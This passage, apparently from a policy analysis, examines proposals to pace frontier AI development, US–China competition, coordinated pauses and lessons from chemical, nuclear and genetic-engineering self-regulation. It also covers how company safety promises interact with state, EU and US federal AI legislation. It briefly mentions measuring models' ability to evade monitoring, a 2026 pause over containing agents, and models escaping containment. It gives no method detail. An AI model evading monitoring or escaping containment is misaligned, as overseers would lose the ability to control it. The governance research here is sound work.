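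The disclosure also worried people who want to enforce a slowdown by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN (2026) suggested in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that smaller, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's strongest could have used more.

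OpenAI prefers to measure how well a model predicts text. Pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls as prediction improves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki expects major new abilities when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

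Unlike a limit on computing power, this one would account for better algorithms in pre-training, but it would also require quick decisions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The company would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

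Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three problems with relying on loss. Developers could make the score worse without making the model weaker. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. And loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models, using figures that 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported. The last column gives public scores from Epoch AI, which measures overall capability in a similar way:

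| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 | 147 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although Epoch AI's scores confirm that o3 was more capable. Kaplan also has a commercial reason to resist this measure, because a crude version would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more of them. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another into 160 with a loss of 0.5 each. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predict the passage equally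 well, but only the second would cross a limit of 0.6 per token. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, but the limit would still have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. In their extreme example of cheating, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily notice that, but might miss subtler tricks. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and progress could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries.

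Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what the July signatories were worried about, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of this research AI performs, but a company could automate most tasks without moving much faster if the remaining ones held it up. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company accused of exceeding a twofold speed-up limit could easily dispute the finding.

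*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. A 15% cap would shift the remaining computing power towards customers and safety research, and auditors would check how each company used its chips. Unlike a cap on a single training run, this would slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test them. The paper roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

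The auditors would have to find all of a company's chips and decide what counts as safety research. A method for making models follow instructions, for example, may also make them more useful. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs this kind of audit, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Such an audit seems the best place to start, since its records would help enforce whatever limit the companies chose later.

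### Companies and countries that stay out

A slowdown by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would give Meta time to catch up, and Mark Zuckerberg has said he wants companies to act individually. As Meta caught up, the others would be more tempted to abandon the agreement. A law would remove this temptation within the United States.

Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall them after release. Many of the best are Chinese. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as America leads China, because beyond that point Chinese developers who have not slowed down would pull ahead.

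The size of this limit depends on China's pace. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while China continues as before, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. If China's pace fell by a quarter, the six-month lead would last two years.

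The lead is also difficult to measure. In July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight model that reached 145 on Epoch AI's scale, about three months after an American model first did. But as of mid-December 2025, no Chinese model on Epoch AI's list had matched the score of OpenAI's o3 from that April. China was therefore at least eight months behind on this measure. Both figures are rough because the scores have wide margins of error, but a government that assumed a three-month lead would plan a slowdown very differently from one that assumed eight months.

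In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' advantage in computing power matters more than the few months' research lead Amodei focuses on. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast once their models were equally capable. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead and still keep pace. He adds that a lead is of little use if China can steal the models, so time spent improving security might protect the lead.

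This is a good reply to the fear that a modest slowdown would make the United States weaker than China. It is less reassuring about the risk of a disaster, because a country with few chips could still cause one with a single dangerous model. Anthropic's disclosure that strong models can need less computing power than people assumed makes that risk more serious. Parrack's figures would also change if export controls failed and China got many more chips.

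Amodei proposes trying to bring China into an agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of agreement. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would limit the speed at which AI improves itself, which Amodei compares to Cold War caps on missiles. He argues that a country gives up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That may be true if both sides comply, but compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles, because satellites that could help count silos can't see how a company uses its chips.

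### From a failed test to a joint pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies stop work only when a test reveals a danger, rather than slow down permanently. The developer of the model that failed the test would pause first, and its rivals would pause related work once they learned of the failure. Researchers would study the danger while developers put precautions in place, and each company would resume once it met agreed safety thresholds.

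OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model in August 2026. Under the scheme, Anthropic, Google and others would then have stopped training models of similar ability. Each would have resumed after showing, for example, that it could contain its agents and detect an attack. In practice, OpenAI announced the danger, but there is little sign that any rival stopped in response.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which cope differently with the law, measurement and outsiders:

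| Version | Competition law | Measurement | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses under public pressure | Low risk if each company really decides alone | Each company can use its own tests | Can ignore the pressure |
| An agreement between developers | High risk without an exemption | Developers have to agree on tests and thresholds | Can refuse to sign |
| One auditor for several developers | Still risky, but rivals see less of one another's information | The same tests for every participant | Can refuse the auditor |
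| A legal duty to test and pause | Little risk | A regulator can set common tests | The law binds domestic companies, but foreign ones may continue |

Companies could start voluntary pauses immediately, but their experience in 2026 suggests that public pressure is too weak. An agreement would give each company more reason to trust its rivals, but it would also give them all a reason not to find danger. If one failed test stopped the whole industry, the company running it would face pressure from its competitors as well as its own managers. A company might also have weeks to prepare its precautions before telling its rivals about the failure, which would let it resume before they could.

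A shared auditor would reduce both problems, because it could run the tests itself and tell everyone the result at the same time. METR already works with several of the leading companies, so it could compare their models without passing on their plans. But using an intermediary does not make an agreement between rivals legal, and the companies could still dismiss the auditor.

A legal duty to pause would best address the problems of competition law and of domestic companies that refuse to join. The law could also include penalties for hiding a failed test. Legislators would still have to choose tests that detect progress in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and revise them as models improved. The law would not bind Chinese developers, so the pause would have to be short enough to preserve the American lead, or come with an agreement that China had reason to keep.

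## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, so it helps to look at industries that have policed themselves for longer. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after a disaster, and nuclear power companies began inspecting one another's plants. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed.

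### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans lost trust in the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989, the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

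The programme's codes prescribed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose by how much and might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

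In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could add up each plant's releases of 246 substances. They weighted each substance by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type.

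Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign that the programme had improved members' performance, but were cautious about saying that it had made it worse. Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could have cited that cut as a success for the programme, although non-members had improved at least as fast as members.

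A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. It followed 3,278 plants until 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee at fewer plants and found increases of 7% to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

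The results were better for safety at work. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that members' plants had fewer accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

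### Why poor performers join

Suppose two companies make the same chemical, one in clean plants and the other in dirty ones. Campaigners and regulators have little reason to bother the clean company, so joining a programme adds little to its reputation. The dirty company faces lawsuits and inspections, and after a spill it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Joining costs it little if the code requires only procedures, and once the pressure eases, it can spend less on cleaning up. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen", because outsiders who see only the membership can't tell the two companies apart.

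The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Many of the dirty companies probably belonged to the trade association before it had a programme, so they had not joined to use the programme as cover. Those that joined later were not noticeably dirtier than existing members. Large companies with famous names were also more likely to belong, and they had an honest reason to want the whole industry to improve.

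King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited research by him and Lenox with helping to improve the programme. From 2005, the association required every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution studies therefore show how the programme worked when companies assessed themselves, but don't settle whether certification fixed it.

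### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals and a regulator

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. As his title suggests, the companies depended on one another, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

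The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which drew on Rees's work, examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 companies ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site, and its evaluation included watching operators handle simulated emergencies.

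INPO matched industry salaries, so its inspectors had less reason to hope for a better-paid job at a plant they were judging. Matching salaries would also ease one of Dave Karpf's worries about embedded evaluators at AI companies. INPO charged each company by the number of reactors it owned, and no company could choose a more lenient institute instead.

Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant it had to shut down. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed all the grades. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, an honor one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged badly rated plants more. A company that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

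INPO's most important test came at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. INPO's concerns led the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission to close the plant, and an INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had found the problems and embarrassed the managers, but it needed the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", to stop the reactors.

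By 2011, the nuclear industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reported that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. Researchers can't easily tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator belonged, which left no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

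INPO did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the regulator had been inspecting the plant for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily judge, because INPO keeps its grades secret. The secrecy may make plant staff more candid, but it means the public has to rely on the regulator to notice if INPO becomes too lenient.

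### Genetic engineering: a pause with a way out

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to join its members in putting off two types of experiment. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) described the first as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before experimenting with other animal DNA.

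The pause lasted about seven months. Many scientists protested, but all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most of the scientists agreed to restart the work, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment.

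*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of protection. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks and showers. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins. The scientists ended most of the pause once they had agreed on how to contain the risk, without waiting for proof that the technology was safe.

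The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. One level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, but companies that took no federal money did not face this pressure.

Congress considered going further, but a bill for a national commission on genetic engineering died in committee. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, turned the guidelines into local law, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated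 twenty years after Asilomar.

Critics complained that the Asilomar meeting ignored biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and the environmental effects of modified crops. Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, two of its organisers, replied that they had deliberately kept the agenda narrow because time was short and those uses seemed remote. But South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that the organisers knew many participants were worried about weapons, feared an alarmist reaction, and ruled the subject out on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly expanding its weapons programme at the time.

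Others objected that scientists were making public policy about their own work. The journalists could report what they heard, but the people an accident might affect had little say in the decision.

Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a joint pause, but an imperfect one for AI. The feared dangers turned out to be small, so the pause may not have prevented any harm. It also covered a few experiments, at a time when most of the scientists had little money at stake. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work on later controversies, partly because of economic self-interest. There was some sign of that problem in 1977, within two years of the meeting, when a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved.

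### Which conditions made the difference?

The cases suggest four conditions that help self-regulation work, and frontier AI companies meet them only in part:

| Condition | Responsible Care, before outside checks | INPO | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, but only on paper | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, and closure | None during the pause; loss of grants from 1976 | None under the White House Accord |
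| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| Few members | No, 130 to 160 firms | Yes, 26 companies | Fairly few laboratories | Yes, but important developers stay out |
| Credible public regulator | Not for the codes | Yes | Yes, for scientists with federal grants | Partly in the EU; not at US federal level |

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as INPO had all four. But a shared reputation was clearly not enough for the chemical industry. Having few members is not enough either. In 2004, the US financial regulator let a handful of large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside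 the industry who know enough to catch a company breaking the rules.

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition on the number of companies. Six signed the White House Accord, far fewer than ran nuclear plants. But most power companies had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without learning much of commercial value. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI would see what Google most wanted to know. The oil spill commission expected a similar problem with drilling technology. AI companies therefore have to rely more on outside evaluators, who are scarce. Microsoft and the Chinese developers also have not joined the accord.

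AI companies share a reputation only to some extent. A disaster could lead to a ban on all of them, and Senator Sanders has already proposed one, but after a smaller accident customers can move to a rival. When OpenAI explained its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented such misbehaviour. After Three Mile Island, a nuclear company would have gained little from claiming that its own safeguards prevented such accidents.

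The accord's weakest point is its lack of sanctions. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they would need trustworthy ratings like INPO's. The US government could refuse to buy from a company that broke its promises, much as the NIH could withhold grants. That would hurt less, because AI companies have many other customers, while most of the biologists depended on the NIH.

A standards body also loses credibility if it lobbies for its members. The American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and campaigned against regulation, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that almost any company could already meet the institute's standards. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI all lobby governments, so it would be wise for them to keep their lobbying separate from the authority.

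The EU can fine AI developers, but no US federal agency has the power to inspect an AI company and shut down its models the way the nuclear regulator shut down the reactors at Peach Bottom. Embedded evaluators don't have that power either.

Researchers would also need better data to tell whether AI companies' self-regulation was working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same way. If every frontier developer had to use the incident-reporting system that the White House is building, researchers with access to the results could find out whether companies that signed the accord had fewer incidents than those that did not.

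## Do company promises prepare public rules or delay them?

AI companies' promises could show legislators which rules are practical, and so help to create a US AI regulator as powerful as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which shut down the Peach Bottom reactors. They could instead persuade legislators that no such regulator is needed.

### How a promise can end a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the second possibility, that company promises delay public rules. The paper is about pollution, but the logic applies to any industry. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can head off a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

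Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public 40, leaving a net gain of 60. If companies offer a promise worth 60, the public can get the same net gain without campaigning, so the campaign ends. The companies have no reason to offer more, and they save the difference between what the law and the promise would cost them.

If the companies keep their word, the public loses nothing and the companies are better off. But if they keep the promise only half the time, it is worth 30 on average, and people who gave up the campaign because they believed it lose 30. People who knew how unreliable the companies were would have kept campaigning. To stop them, a company known to keep half its promises would have to promise something worth 120, which is more than the law itself is worth. Honest companies therefore benefit when outsiders can check their promises.

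Companies have to promise more when a law is easier to win. If an accident angers voters and reduces the cost of a campaign from 40 to 10, companies have to offer 90. If a hostile president raises the cost above 100, nobody will campaign and companies don't need to offer anything. Any promise they make then is a bonus for the public, because no law was going to pass.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this with data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more as the threat grew. So the threat of a law can change what companies do, though this doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws. An AI company's promise is also less reliable than a factory's filter, even if both look equally good when the campaign for regulation ends. The factory is unlikely to remove a filter it has installed,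 while the AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework.

Later models reach more mixed conclusions. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a 2017 paper by Egorov and Harstad, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delays. When no regulator is ready to act, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which benefits activists. When a regulator is ready, companies do so to prevent public regulation, and activists are worse off. Lyon (2000) considered agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest help in return for meeting environmental goals. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes stronger ones impossible. The lack of a law may therefore explain the weak agreement, rather than the reverse.

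### Do promises change people's minds?

The theory assumes that people who want a law will accept something weaker. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with separate experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

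The result for activists is the most worrying because campaigns depend on them. But the experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a voluntary programme, and legislatures also respond to lobbying, elections and disasters. In other experiments, news that companies had changed their practices made people more likely to support a law, though the effect depended on their politics. A company's action can suggest that the problem is under control, but it can also convince people that the problem is real and affordable to fix.

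Microsoft and the Chinese developers have not joined the White House Accord. If Malhotra and colleagues' finding applies to AI, the accord should therefore weaken support for a law less than one that every developer had joined.

### From company framework to legal duty

The best evidence that promises prepare the way for law comes from California, New York and the EU. All three have passed laws that require large developers to have something like the safety frameworks that companies invented, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027:

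| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Taken from company practice | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | The same | Safety frameworks, tests of dangerous abilities, outside evaluation |
| Added by the law | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use; protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office to oversee developers | A report to the EU's AI Office on each new model; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
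| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

SB 53's opening findings state that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Legislators took what the more careful companies were doing voluntarily and required it of every developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models above the law's computing threshold. This closely matches what Amodei says should happen.

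The law also allows California's attorney general to seek a fine when a company breaks its own framework. A promise in that document is therefore no longer purely voluntary, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped its general promise to stop from the voluntary policy. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because it requires a company to publish and justify important changes to its legal framework but doesn't require it to promise to stop.

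Vague wording is also a problem, because when the state enforces rules that a company wrote, the company can use their ambiguity to avoid penalties. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had not intended the safeguards to apply to that model.

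New York's law shows how a modest rule can limit later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Most of the remaining text now follows California's SB 53, which was based on company practice and gave New York a ready alternative to a stricter law.

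Hochul had other reasons to compromise, including heavy lobbying and threats from the Trump administration to sue states over their AI laws. New York also kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and gained an office that could develop expertise. In both states, company practice probably made a law easier to pass but also weaker. But California's Governor Newsom had already vetoed the stronger SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law.

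The order was different in Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its main duties for powerful general-purpose models in December 2023, when most developers had not yet published a safety framework. The companies' promises can't have persuaded the EU to legislate. Their methods mattered later, when the Code's drafters had to explain how a developer could meet duties that the Act stated in a few lines.

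The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and a company that breaks it is not automatically breaking the law. The Act sets the fines, which for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could reach $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe is the clearest case of promises complementing law, because the duty to comply existed before most of the promises.

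### Federal attempts to override the states

In Washington, the dispute has been over whether to override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so supporters of overriding state laws still needed Congress.

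The 2025 ban would have replaced the state laws it blocked with very little federal law. Companies' voluntary frameworks would then have substituted for law as the main protection against catastrophic risks in the United States. But the ban's supporters mostly argued that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. They might have wanted the ban just as much if no company had published a framework.

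Later proposals offered more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

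Anthropic then gave critics their best example of a company trying to limit future regulation. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He had three main complaints:

- **Evaluators.** Outside evaluators would assess companies, but they could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.
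- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators' findings. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.
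- **State law.** The bill would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might be harder to stop than it is now.

These provisions are worse together than any one of them is alone. If evaluators prove too lenient, states can't step in and the federal regulator can't write stricter rules, so only Congress could fix the problem. Unlike a weak company promise, a weak law with preemption prevents state legislators from changing their minds later.

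Anthropic had a reason to want courts involved, because the Trump administration had already targeted the company and a judge could stop officials from blocking a model to punish its maker. Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated research. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it made a much stronger federal law its condition for preemption.

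After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the planned revision. Amodei's November principles were much closer to what the critics wanted, because they called for licensed testers and let states go further than federal law in most areas. The episode suggests that a company can try to lock in weak rules while sincerely asking for regulation, and that publicity can make it back down, though the public saw this draft only because someone leaked it.

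### The day of the Accord

On 29 September 2026, while chief executives were meeting Trump at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass an AI safety bill. It would have created a board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security.

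Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. Hours later, the White House released the accord, in which companies promised to do some of the same things voluntarily.

There is little evidence that the promise displaced the bill, although the timing suggests it did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons, and the accord is not among them. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

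Momentum had also faded before the companies signed anything:

| Date in September 2026 | Event in Congress |
|---|---|
| 10 | A bipartisan Senate bill may arrive the following week, Gold reports |
| 15 | Roll Call finds no consensus in Congress, with Trump still opposed to regulation |
| 16 | The chance of a law before the November elections is almost gone, Everett and Gold report |
| By 17 | The Senate blocks a Republican's "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune |
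| 29, early morning | Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar say that their talks have stalled, Everett and Gold report |
| 29, later | Cruz blocks Warner's bill, and the White House releases the accord |

Companies may have influenced these talks in private, and senators may have known that an agreement was coming. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that several chief executives were publicly asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back.

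House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence that company promises substitute for public rules. After the White House meeting, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" with its internal controls and layers of review. He used the companies' promise to explain why Congress could take its time. But he already opposed new rules, so he might have found another explanation if the companies had refused to sign.

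Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described the same process as preparation for law, whereas another member of his party saw the voluntary agreement as a reason to wait. Tillis wanted the industry to work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and thought this could guide state legislatures.

Because Trump opposed regulation, a federal law would have needed either his consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In the terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, the cost of winning such a law was probably above 100, and the companies did not need to offer anything to prevent it. The accord looks more like one of Lyon's weak agreements, which a government uses when it can't or won't do more. If so, it had displaced little legislation by September. It could still displace a law in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and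 one becomes easier to win.

### Three bills that go further

The accord clearly did not stop legislators from writing stronger bills. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would move companies from what they already do:

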